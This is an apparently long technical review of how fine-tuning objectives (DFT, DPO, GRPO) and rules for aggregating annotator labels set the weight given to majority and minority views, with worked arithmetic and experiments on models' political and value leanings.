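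They also found that the baseline, a constant c that developers subtract from every reward, has an unexpected effect when a model trains on stored responses. It sets how much training discourages bad behaviour relative to encouraging good behaviour. With rewards of 1 and −1, the weights become 1 − c and −1 − c. At c = −0.5, a success has a weight of 1.5 and a failure has a weight of −0.5. At c = −1, the weights are 2 and 0, which is equivalent to filtered SFT. When a model trains on its own fresh responses, the baseline makes no difference on average. A developer using stored responses to reduce flattery could therefore get quite different results by changing a constant that textbooks present as a way to reduce noise.

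### Weights from the model's own probabilities

The lower bound behind filtered SFT loosens during training, and Qin and Springenberg tighten it with importance-weighted SFT. This method gives each response that passes the filter the weight q(y)/π_ref(y), where π_ref is the model that produced the data and q is a distribution the developer can choose. A q closer to the model in training tightens the bound but can make the weights more extreme, so the developer has to compromise. For example, a response with a probability of 10% under π_ref counts double if its probability under q is 20%, and half if it is 5%. A model trained this way scored 66.7% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and 64.1% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and it outperformed ordinary SFT on the same data.

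Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) uses a simpler weight, the model's current probability for each token. The gradient of the SFT loss −log π is −∇π/π, so a response with a probability of 1% gets a push a hundred times larger, per unit of change in its probability, than one the model is certain of. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Generalization of SFT* that this factor of 1/π makes models overfit to unusual examples. They cancel it by multiplying the loss on each token by the token's probability, which training treats as a fixed number. A token with a probability of 0.9 then counts 90 times as much as one with a probability of 0.01.

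Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 mathematics examples. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the average score on five benchmarks rose from 15.9 to 18.0 with SFT and to 31.6 with DFT. For Llama 3.2-3B, it rose from 1.2 to 3.2 with SFT and to 4.7 with DFT. DFT outscored SFT on all five models, though the margin varied a great deal.

This would have a less encouraging effect on values. With the earlier 900 examples that answer A and 100 that answer B, ordinary SFT leads to 90% A and 10% B. Multiplying by the probability turns the DFT objective into 900·p(A) + 100·p(B), which is highest when p(A) = 1. Trained for long enough, a model free to fit the data would never answer B. An answer that starts with a low probability also has little weight at first, so its probability rises slowly. Losing B may do no harm in mathematics, where it is often just an odd way of writing the same solution, but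 on a contested moral question it would mean losing the minority's view.

Importance weighting avoids this problem in the ideal case where q equals the current model. Dividing by π_ref cancels the majority's greater frequency in the data, so training doesn't push the model from one accepted answer towards the other. Two methods that both weight by the model's probability can therefore treat minority opinions very differently if only one of them divides by π_ref.

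Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, treat DFT as a form of reward-weighted regression and find the same feedback loop. DFT gives a tighter bound than SFT, but it concentrates on examples that already have high probability under the model. Training then makes those examples even more likely, and the model drifts away from its starting point. To limit this drift, they add a small KL penalty that keeps the model close to the base model. They compared the methods on medical questions with Llama 2-7B and on mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B.

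| Method | Medical, 10,000 examples | Medical, 100,000 examples | Maths, 10,000 examples | Maths, 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 31.4 | 31.4 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| SFT | 33.4 | 35.7 | 16.7 | 19.2 |
| DFT | 29.2 | 38.1 | 27.8 | 26.0 |
| Anchored SFT | 42.0 | 40.0 | 28.8 | 30.5 |

With 10,000 medical examples, DFT left the model worse than before training. The anchored version, which adds a KL penalty, succeeded, but the penalty alone doesn't explain why, since ordinary SFT with a KL penalty scored only 31.0 on the same data. A stronger penalty should preserve more of the base model's values, including any that the new data were meant to change, but the tests measured only accuracy.

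Developers haven't settled on one rule. *InfoSFT* (2026) gives the most weight to tokens of medium confidence. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) stops training on a token once its probability has risen more than 28% above its value in a recent copy of the model. That experiment comes a little closer to values, because it tested models on unrelated tasks after training them on mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on TruthfulQA fell from 66.1 to 63.1 with ordinary SFT but rose to 67.2 with the new rule. Its score for following instructions fell from 73.9 to 54.4 with SFT but only to 73.0 with the rule. Both runs drew their training examples from the same mathematics dataset, so the weighting of tokens can affect behaviour that the data don't cover.

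### The weight inside DPO

DPO has no visible weights, and every preference pair enters its loss once. To find the hidden weight, write w for the preferred response, l for the rejected one and μ for the reference model, usually the model as it was before DPO. The loss on a pair is −log σ(h), where

h = β log[π(w)/μ(w)] − β log[π(l)/μ(l)]

The derivative of −log σ(h) with respect to h is −σ(−h), so each update raises log π(w) and lowers log π(l) with a weight of β·σ(−h). The margin h measures how much further the model has moved towards the preferred response than towards the rejected one. When h is −2, the model has moved the wrong way and σ(−h) is 0.88. This value falls to 0.12 at h = 2 and 0.02 at h = 4. Updates therefore give the most weight to pairs the model ranks wrongly and little weight to pairs it has already learned.

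"Wrongly" here means relative to the reference model. At the start of training, h is zero for every pair, so all pairs have the same weight, even those where the reference model strongly prefers the rejected response.

These weights matter most when the labels conflict. Suppose 900 pairs prefer A to B and 100 prefer B to A. Training balances when h for A over B reaches log 9, or about 2.2. Each majority pair then has a weight of 0.1 and each dissenting pair a weight of 0.9, so each side's weights total 90. How much of the minority's preference the model keeps depends on β, because h includes β as a factor. At the balance point, the odds of A over B have grown by a factor of 9^(1/β). At β = 1, that factor is 9, and a model that began by preferring A 50% of the time ends at 90%, the same as the data. At β = 0.1, a common setting, the factor is about 3.5 billion, and the same model ends up preferring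 A almost every time.

When β is small, training can turn a slim majority in the labels into a large one in the model's answers. If 55% of the labels favour A, a model that starts out choosing A 50% of the time ends at 55% with β = 1 and at 88% with β = 0.1. The same arithmetic applies to a reward model followed by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, because the fitted scores differ by the log of the odds in the labels and the exponential formula divides that difference by β. Real training stops well before reaching these values, but the tendency may help explain why Liu, Xu and colleagues found that post-trained models can lean further towards the majority than their data did. A higher β gives more weight to the reference model's preferences and less to the majority among the labels.

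Reward scale can't affect DPO directly, because DPO uses no scores. But this also means that a pair in which one response is slightly more polite starts with the same weight as a pair in which one response is dangerous. If annotators disagree, DPO can't take into account how strongly each of them felt.

The loss also depends only on the gap between the two responses. Le Roux and colleagues note that the loss can improve while the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls further. The lost probability goes to other responses, which the annotators may never have compared.

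### GRPO and the spread of rewards

In GRPO, a response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The rest of the objective caps how far one update can go and subtracts β times the KL divergence from a reference model (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Dynamic Important Example Mining for Reinforcement Finetuning*).

A prompt whose responses all score the same therefore affects training only through the KL term, so GRPO can adjust only those values on which the model's own responses already vary. If all 16 sampled responses flatter the user and the reward model gives each the same low score, the scores do not push the model away from flattery, however low they are, because the group contains no higher-scoring alternative.

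For pass-or-fail rewards, the effect of dividing by the standard deviation can be calculated exactly. Let p be the fraction of responses that pass. In *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) split the policy gradient into a part from successes and a part from failures. Before any division, successes occur with probability p and have an advantage of 1 − p, while failures occur with probability 1 − p and have an advantage of −p. The prompt's update is therefore p(1 − p) times the average gradient of the successes minus that of the failures. The standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so dividing by it leaves a weight of √(p(1 − p)), the factor that Huang, Zeng and colleagues reported.

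Dividing by the average reward p instead gives a weight of 1 − p. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes this method. The table below shows the weights for 16 responses. Only comparisons within a row matter, because the learning rate can rescale a whole row.

| Advantage divided by | 1 of 16 passes | 8 of 16 pass | 15 of 16 pass |
|---|---|---|---|
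| Nothing | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Standard deviation (GRPO) | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Average reward | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.06 |

GRPO's division raises the weight of a prompt with nearly unanimous scores from about a quarter to about half that of an evenly split one. Within such a group, the one response that differs from the rest also receives a very large advantage. If 15 responses refuse a request, one complies, and the checker rewards compliance, the compliant response has an advantage of 3.9 and each refusal has −0.26. If the checker rewards refusal, the compliant response has −3.9. GRPO therefore quickly reinforces or suppresses rare behaviour, provided that the behaviour appears in the sample.

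Scores from a reward model raise a different problem, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the differences. In a group of two responses, the advantages are −1 and 1 whether the scores are 0 and 1 or 0.50 and 0.51. A trivial preference about tone then counts as much as the difference between safe and dangerous advice. In the exponential formula, dividing rewards by the standard deviation has the same effect as multiplying β by it, so prompts with close scores get a much lower temperature. Suppose two responses start out equally likely and score 0.50 and 0.51, with β = 1. Without the division, the probability of the higher-scoring response would rise only from 50% to 50.2%. With the division, and the standard deviation held at its starting value, it would rise to 88%, the same as for scores of 0 and 1.

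Multiplying every reward by ten makes no difference to GRPO, because the standard deviation it divides by also grows tenfold. But if a developer adds a helpfulness score to a safety score, doubling the safety score makes safety count for more wherever the sampled responses differ in safety. If they are all equally safe, the safety score cancels out and the update depends only on helpfulness. Setting β to zero, as Wen and colleagues did in their GRPO runs, removes the explicit pull back towards the reference model's values.

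Experiments have compared some of these choices on tasks with checkable answers. Tajwar and colleagues report that dividing by the average reward made sampling at test time up to 20 times more efficient than GRPO did. Wen and colleagues applied the weight 1 − p to SFT on expert solutions, estimating p from two sampled answers per question. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen3-1.7B scored 52.2 after ordinary SFT, 57.4 after weighted SFT and 59.4 after GRPO, which used eight samples per question. The model had scored 56.4 before this training, so the weights helped mostly by preventing the damage that ordinary SFT caused.

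Tan and colleagues add another layer of weighting to GRPO. At each step, they give more weight to examples whose gradients align with the gradient of the whole batch, and set any weight that would be negative to zero. This improved results on reasoning tasks with images and text by about 1% to 6% and increased training time by 1.2%. An example whose gradient opposes the batch's may well be noise in mathematics, but among value-laden prompts it could be the only one that represents a minority's view, and the same rule could give it zero weight.

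## How much does each annotator count?

When a question has no checkable answer, the scores that become weights usually come from annotators. Developers seldom assign each annotator an explicit weight. An annotator's influence depends on whom the developers recruit, how many items each person rates, whose work the developers discard, and how they handle disagreements.

### Recruitment, filters and reliability weights

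Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and gave each of them five chatbot responses to rate. Each person therefore contributed the same share of the ratings, but political groups did not, because the sample included 587 liberals and 208 conservatives, counting those who leaned either way. To give the two groups equal influence, a developer would have to weight each conservative's ratings about 2.8 times as heavily as each liberal's. When annotators can label as many items as they like, the most prolific ones also have more influence than the others.

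Filters give some recruits a weight of zero. Ali and colleagues removed about a quarter of their recruits for failing attention checks, finishing in under five minutes, or giving the same rating on every scale. These rules target carelessness, but filters can also exclude people who disagree with the researchers. Coyne (2026) notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that when OpenAI hired annotators for InstructGPT, it tended to reject applicants who agreed with the researchers' labels less than 75% of the time. Anthropic did not filter by agreement for a similar project in 2022, and banned only a few people whose work was very poor.

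Reliability weighting is a softer filter. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes a version in which annotator u prefers response i to response j with probability

σ(γ_u(s_i − s_j))

where s is a response's score and γ_u is the annotator's reliability. The model estimates both from the comparisons. Suppose that the two scores in each pair differ by 1. An annotator who picks the higher-scoring response 90% of the time gets a γ of 2.2, one who picks it 60% of the time gets 0.4, and one who picks it half the time gets zero. When two responses are nearly tied, a comparison moves their scores in proportion to γ, so the first annotator counts more than five times as much as the second.

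This works well if everyone is trying to judge the same thing. But the scores come mostly from the majority, so an annotator with consistent minority views will match the scores less often and look unreliable. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) describes an older model in which some comparisons follow the scores and others follow their exact opposite. If such a model places a persistent dissenter in the second group, it will count that person's votes for B as evidence for A.

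### What one score does with a split public

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A, 40% prefer B, and all of them are sure. The best-fitting reward model scores A higher than B by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. It would learn the same difference if every annotator were nearly indifferent and picked A 60% of the time.

The reward gap still reflects how the annotators split, but a low β exaggerates that split, as in DPO. If the model starts out equally likely to give either response, optimization leads it to favor one over the other by 60 to 40 at β = 1 and by about 98 to 2 at β = 0.1.

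Combining labels before training makes the majority larger still. Imagine many prompts with this same split, and three annotators drawn at random for each.

| Rule | Labels that favour A | Reward gap | A's probability at β = 0.5 | A's probability at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all three labels | 60% | 0.405 | 69% | 98.3% |
| Keep the majority's label | 65% | 0.610 | 77% | 99.8% |
| Keep only unanimous prompts | 77% | 1.216 | 92% | over 99.9% |

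The unanimity rule also discards 72% of the prompts. A developer might adopt it simply to get cleaner data, but this would more than double the odds in favour of the majority before training started.

### Pooled comparisons behave like a Borda count

When there are more than two responses, the one most annotators like best can get a lower reward-model score than another. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what a reward model learns when labels depend on "hidden context", meaning anything that influences an annotator's choice but that the model isn't given, such as the annotator's identity. They proved that the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average chance of winning a comparison against the others.

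Suppose annotators compare three responses, with each pair compared equally often. 60% of annotators rank them A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons, B wins 70% (40% against A and 100% against C), and C wins 20%. B therefore gets the highest score, about 0.31 above A's, although a majority prefers A to both alternatives. If a model starts with all three equally likely, optimizing at β = 0.1 gives B a probability of about 95%. If the comparisons had left out C, which nobody ranks first, A would have got 98%.

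Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the minimum of the loss, the predicted win rate of each response must match its actual one:

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Borda(y)

The left side depends on y only through its score r(y) and rises with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data and a score for each response that can be set independently. Real reward models share parameters across responses, and Halpern and colleagues describe cases in which a simple linear reward model ranks one response above another even though every annotator preferred the second.

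The outcome also depends on which responses are in the pool. A language model often produces several paraphrases of one answer, and adding these near-copies can change the scores of the other responses, as adding C did for A and B. Halpern and colleagues describe one remedy, which gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours.

If developers replace the labels on each pair with the majority's choice, the reward model instead ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. Voting theorists call this the Copeland rule, and it puts A first. This relabelling, which looks like data cleaning, can therefore determine whether a model prefers the majority's favourite or a compromise.

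Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda counts also reward dishonest labelling. If the 60% who favour A pretend to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 60%. Annotators would need to know the rule and coordinate to do this. That seems unlikely among paid strangers, but less unlikely if a campaign group could volunteer feedback.

Borda is still a reasonable rule, since it favours answers that most people find acceptable over ones that divide them, but it ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants, most of whom come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. From their comparisons, the assistant learns to leave the grant out, which spares the majority a small annoyance but deprives poorer students of very useful information.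 If 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from the information and 20% gain 10, including it produces an average gain of 1.2 units, yet four comparisons in five go against it.

Their experiment used a real dataset in which half of the comparisons reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness, without marking which is which. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick an assistant into harmful answers, and counted how often the harmful response scored above the safe one. The rate was 52.4% after training on the helpfulness half, 3.7% on the harmlessness half and 25.1% on both. They then trained models that predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. In one version, ranking responses by the low end of that range cut the rate from 32.1% to 13.4% without changing how accurately the model judged helpfulness. This method doesn't require a record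 of the instruction behind each label, but it does require a decision to favor whichever objective is less satisfied.

### An experiment on groups and disagreement

Ali and colleagues ran the most direct test of how annotators' influence affects a trained model. An uncensored 7-billion-parameter model wrote responses to gender-related prompts. Participants rated 1,761 prompt-response pairs on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. An average of 3.1 people rated each item, for a total of 27,375 ratings across the five scales. The raters did not all agree on 85% of items.

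Groups differed on average. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. For emotional awareness, conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants. But people within each group also disagreed widely. Within-group agreement on toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 on Krippendorff's α, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A person's group is therefore a weak predictor of how they will rate a given response.

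Ali and colleagues then used DPO to fine-tune seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on feedback from one group at a time. Each comparison used the same number of ratings from each group. GPT-4o-mini scored the results on a scale from 0 to 1. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Emotional awareness was 0.049 higher with liberals' ratings than with conservatives', and 0.046 higher with White participants' ratings than with Black participants'. Training on toxicity ratings had no significant effect on emotional awareness, or vice versa. The emotional awareness scores don't show that one group's feedback is better, because GPT-4o-mini's scoring may match some groups' views of emotional awareness more closely than others'.

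The rule for handling disagreement had a larger effect than the choice of group. Ali and colleagues compared five rules on the toxicity data.

| Rule | Change in toxicity compared with the untuned model |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings for each item | −0.229 |
| Keep the most common rating | −0.158 |
| Keep one rater's answer at random | −0.146 |
| Keep only items on which all raters agree | −0.039 |

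Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters contains useful information. They may be right, but the five rules also leave different amounts of data. Raters disagreed on about 85% of the 1,761 items, so the unanimity rule would keep only around 260, which could explain most of its poor result.

Ties are a likelier explanation for majority voting's result than the amount of data, because averaging also leaves one label per item and did almost as well as keeping every rating. With about three raters and five possible answers, there is often no most common rating. Ali and colleagues broke ties at random, so majority voting would often amount to picking one rater by chance, and its result is close to that of the rule that always does so. More raters per item might have narrowed the gap. Averaging's good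 result also suggests that capturing how strongly people felt mattered more than keeping their opinions separate.

Two other comparisons fit this reading. Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242. When Ali and colleagues dropped the neutral ratings and converted the rest to a yes-or-no scale, the reduction was 0.198. When they trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by 0.020.

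Lower toxicity is also a goal most people share. The experiment shows that, in models chosen for their lack of safety training, an aggregation rule can measurably change behaviour on prompts about gender. It did not test whether any of the five rules preserves a minority's view of a contested question.

### The case for ordinary aggregation

Pooling everyone's labels makes sense if disagreement is mostly noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model ranks responses by their average benefit to annotators if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. They also proved that no method that relies only on comparisons can recover that average in every case, so the problem lies partly in the data and a better formula can't always fix it.

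Some labels may not reflect any opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated the same thing more than once. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot conversations, one annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by 15 points or more. They judged that 57% showed no real preference and 32% showed a preference made up on the spot. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful various prompts were. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

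A developer might respond by dropping the least consistent annotators. In PluriHarms, doing so reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the less consistent half, so a filter meant to improve quality would also raise the average harm rating. Part of this difference may arise because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether such a filter leads to a better reward model.

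Preserving disagreement doesn't always help either. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) trained classifiers on HateXplain, a set of 20,148 social media posts, each labelled hateful, offensive or normal by three people. With majority labels, accuracy was 80% on posts where the annotators agreed and 58% where they didn't. Training on the proportions of labels instead left both figures almost unchanged. Giving each annotator a separate output and averaging the outputs lowered accuracy on disputed posts to 55%, although the classifier became much less confident when it was wrong. Accuracy may be the wrong measure for these posts, since it requires treating one label as correct when the annotators disagreed.

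Evidence of widespread pluralism can also be weaker than it looks. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people rating each prompt. On 79% of the 107 prompts, a majority approved at least two responses, so choosing a single winner would discard an answer that most raters accepted. But participants accepted 65% of responses overall, and accepting responses at random at that rate would produce the same pattern on about 80% of prompts. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of real pluralism. For example, Malaysia's independence can be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined Malaya to form Malaysia.

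### Other rules for a divided public

Some researchers minimise the loss of the worst-served group instead of the average loss. Coyne cites a 2024 method by Ramesh and colleagues that prioritises groups with the highest cumulative loss. In the 60 to 40 example, let d be A's lead in reward. A's supporters then have a loss of log(1 + e^(−d)) and B's supporters a loss of log(1 + e^d). The larger loss is smallest when d = 0, so the reward model gives both responses the same reward, which doesn't push later training towards either. A 99 to 1 split would give the same result. The rule protects small groups, but it also gives them as much influence as everyone else combined, and the developer chooses how to divide annotators into groups.

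With a distributional target, the model should give each answer as often as people do, so a 60 to 40 split among people should stay 60 to 40 in the model. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on the share of Americans who gave each answer in opinion surveys. On questions outside the training set, the average distance between the model's answers and the public's fell from 0.22 to 0.13. A second version, trained on answers from a game show, got worse at creative writing.

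A model can match the public as a whole and still misrepresent every group within it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives the example of two equally large groups, one choosing A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' opinions still matches the overall figure of 50%. Checking each group separately would catch the error, but dividing respondents into smaller groups makes each group's estimate less certain.

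Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, makes the weights explicit. A model learns to predict how each annotator would label an item, and the developer then chooses which people or groups decide, and in what proportions. This method requires records of who gave which label. Muhumuza and colleagues could not try jury learning on HateXplain because the dataset contains no demographic information.

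Maximal lotteries, a method from voting theory, assign each response a probability so that no other mix of responses would beat the chosen mix in a majority vote. Although the method can randomise, it doesn't give minorities a proportional share. Halpern and colleagues note that a response that beats every rival by majority gets a probability of 100%. The lottery spreads probability over several responses when majorities form a cycle, with most annotators preferring A to B, most preferring B to C, and most preferring C to A.

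Asking annotators better questions may help more than finding better rules for combining their answers. One comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent public from a bitterly divided one, because both produce a 50-50 split. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per person can be enough to tell them apart, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured.

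### What would justify unequal weights?

Whether one annotator should count more than another depends on why a developer asks annotators at all. Coyne distinguishes three possible roles.

Annotators may be an *extension* of the developer, applying its judgement to more cases than its staff could handle. In that case, it makes sense to weight annotators by how often they agree with the developer, as OpenAI's 75% threshold in effect did, and they don't need to resemble the public.

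Annotators' judgments may serve as evidence, and the weight each annotator should get then depends on the question. If it is factual, such as whether medical advice is sound, experts should get more weight. If it is what a community finds offensive, each group should count in proportion to its size, and disagreement is part of what the developer is trying to measure. High agreement between annotators is therefore a sign of quality only for the factual question.

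Or annotators may have *authority*, like members of a small legislature whose decisions bind the developer even when it disagrees. Coyne argues that this authority depends on choosing annotators at random or to represent the public. The developer could then give extra weight to groups that the sample underrepresents, but weighting people by their agreement with the developer would defeat the purpose of giving them authority.

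How much the inconsistent annotators in PluriHarms should count depends on whether annotators supply evidence or have authority. If they supply evidence, someone whose ratings change with the wording is unreliable and should count for less, but if they have authority, the case for excluding inconsistent annotators is much weaker, since voters don't lose their vote for changing their minds. Reliability weighting raises the same issue, because it lowers the influence of both careless people and consistent dissenters.

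Coyne finds that developers often mix these roles without noticing. InstructGPT's annotators had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but their instructions didn't make clear whether to apply company policy, public opinion or their own judgement. Some of the disagreement that later rules are meant to resolve may come from annotators answering different questions. A developer creates a more serious problem if it selects annotators who share its views and then claims that the public shaped its model, because it appears to pass to the public a responsibility that it has kept.

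He mainly recommends dividing the task and weighting annotators differently for each part. For example, doctors could judge whether an answer about vaccines is accurate, a representative panel could judge whether its tone is respectful, and the developer's staff could judge whether it follows company policy.

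## How closely do a model's values follow the proportions in its data?

Whatever rule developers use to weight annotators, some opinions get a larger share of the training data than others. According to the formula for weighted frequencies, a model free to fit the data would reproduce those shares exactly. Liu and colleagues tested how closely real models match the shares by varying them while keeping the questions fixed.

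They used the survey questions described earlier, on which the majorities of two American groups disagree. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who have no more than a high school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They set half the questions aside for testing and wrote 25 reworded versions of each of the others, which gave 1,300 to 2,500 training examples per comparison. For each comparison they built eleven datasets. The share of examples with the first group's majority answer rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%, and the rest had the second group's answer.

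Three pretrained models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B) went through five training sequences: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by DPO and GRPO in either order. In SFT, the mixture set how often each group's answer appeared. In DPO, every pair contained both answers, and the mixture set how often each was preferred. In GRPO, it set how often each answer was rewarded. Every stage before the last used an even mixture, so most models entered the last stage without a strong leaning toward either group's answers.

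The agreement score, Agr(p), is the one defined earlier: among the answers that match either group's majority, the fraction that match the first group's. Here p is the first group's share of the data. The amplification score shows how much further the model leans than its data did:

Amp(p) = Agr(p) − p when p > 0.5, and p − Agr(p) when p < 0.5

If 70% of the examples give the Democratic answer and the model's agreement with Democrats is 0.9, the amplification is 0.2, or 20 points. A negative score means the model leans less strongly than its data or leans the opposite way.

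### Amplification on familiar questions

The table shows the scores averaged over the three models, the three comparisons and the eight mixtures from 10% to 90% that favour one side. Since agreement can't exceed 100%, the highest possible average is 25 points.

| Training sequence | Questions covered in training | Questions not covered |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
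| SFT, GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

On covered questions, SFT alone and SFT followed by DPO produced more than 60% of the maximum amplification. Some of this comes from the scoring, which counts only the model's most probable answer. If the two groups' answers were scattered at random over the 25 versions of each question, a model that learned every question's proportions perfectly and gave its most probable answer would have an average amplification of about 21 points. The SFT result could therefore occur even if the model learned nothing more lopsided than its data.

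Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the models' full probabilities and still found amplification, but less of it, and the drop was largest for SFT. Their second score measures how much closer the model is to one group's actual distribution of answers than to the other's, relative to the distance between the groups. This score can also overstate amplification. If 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans answer yes, a model that answers yes with 70% probability gets the maximum Democratic score, even if exactly 70% of the answers in its training data were yes.

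The models' confidence can be scored from 0, an even spread over the options, to 1, certainty. Models trained with SFT on an even mixture scored below 0.25, while those that then went through DPO scored about 0.7. This suggests that SFT mostly copies the mixture into the model's probabilities, and that a majority in the data produces near-unanimous answers only when the model has to pick one option. DPO makes the probabilities themselves more one-sided.

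Liu and colleagues suggest that the sequence of SFT, DPO and then GRPO may score low because GRPO has little to learn from. After DPO, the model is so confident that its eight sampled answers to a question are often identical. This explanation fits their later finding that the sequence also preserves the most of a model's earlier leaning, so the low score probably doesn't mean that the sequence copies the data faithfully.

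### New questions, reasoning and dilution

On questions outside the training data, models still leaned towards the group that dominated their data, but usually by less than the data did. Across the eleven mixtures, the data lay on average 27 points from an even split. The models' agreement scores lay 30 to 37 points from an even split on questions the training data covered, and 9 to 26 points on new ones. The effect on new questions was weakest for education, perhaps because education predicts a less coherent set of opinions than party does. Most of the change came as the first group's share rose from 30% to 70%, and more extreme mixtures added little.

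When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, the effect of the mixture mostly reversed too, so that the answers of a model trained mainly on one group now matched the other group's more closely. The models seem to have learned which number to choose more than which opinion to express. A tendency to choose high or low numbers could also explain part of the shift on new questions. In the religion data, for instance, the evangelical majority's answer had the higher number on 67% of the covered questions.

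Reasoning before answering brought the models much closer to the proportions in their data. Liu and colleagues added to the SFT and DPO training data short chains of reasoning, written by GPT-5.4, in favour of each answer. The trained models then wrote their own reasoning before choosing, and their agreement rose roughly in line with the mixture, without general amplification. But reasoning made the public instruction-tuned versions of the three models less neutral when Liu and colleagues tested them without training them on opinions. Their average distance from equal agreement was 14 points with direct answers and 21 with reasoning.

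Real post-training data consist mostly of other tasks, so Liu and colleagues also mixed the 2,500 party examples with up to 12,500 general knowledge questions. Amplification fell slightly at a ratio of one to one and didn't fall consistently after that. The formula for weighted frequencies predicts this, because it depends only on the relative weights of different answers to the same prompt. An imbalance in the party examples therefore isn't harmless just because their effective share of the data is small. But the number of party examples never changed, and they made up one-sixth of even the most diluted mixture.

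### Undoing an earlier preference

Whether balanced data can remove a model's political leaning depends on the method. Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with SFT on only Republican or only Democratic answers, then varied the share of Democratic answers in a second stage. The table shows the results on covered questions, where an agreement score between 0.4 and 0.6 counts as neutral.

| Second stage | After SFT on Republican answers | After SFT on Democratic answers |
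|---|---|---|
| SFT | Neutral at 50% Democratic | Neutral at 50% Democratic |
| DPO | Neutral at 70% | Democratic at 40%, Republican at 30% |
| GRPO | Still Republican at 100% | Neutral at 20% or less |

A second round of SFT largely overwrote the first, but balanced data had little effect with DPO. By the earlier arithmetic, evenly split labels leave any starting preference unchanged. At this experiment's β of 0.1, labels that are 70% Democratic would multiply the odds of a Democratic answer by about 4,800, enough to offset even a very strong Republican preference.

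GRPO failed completely in one case, where the model trained on Republican answers stayed Republican even though the reward always favoured the Democratic answer. The model presumably almost never sampled a Democratic answer, so there was nothing to reward. Sequences that used both DPO and GRPO after SFT were also unreliable. For each pretrained model, Liu and colleagues started from eleven SFT models with different leanings. When they applied DPO and then GRPO, no final mixture restored equal agreement for 4 of the Llama models, 5 of the Qwen models and 8 of the OLMo models.

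An early preference can also persist without showing in a model's answers. Where later training had altered a clear initial preference, halving the last stage's changes to the model's parameters switched 32% to 38% of the tested answers to the other group's side. Where later training had kept the initial preference, only 2% to 3% switched. Two models with the same agreement score can therefore differ in how easily further changes to their parameters would shift their answers.

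### Preferences passed on through distillation

Developers often train a small "student" model on a larger "teacher" model's answers, a practice called distillation. Liu and colleagues tested whether a teacher's political or religious leaning would pass to the student when none of the questions asked for opinions. They chose pairs of Llama-3.1-8B teachers with opposite leanings and had each teacher answer 5,000 questions from a test of common sense, general knowledge or school mathematics. They then trained three smaller models to reproduce the answers.

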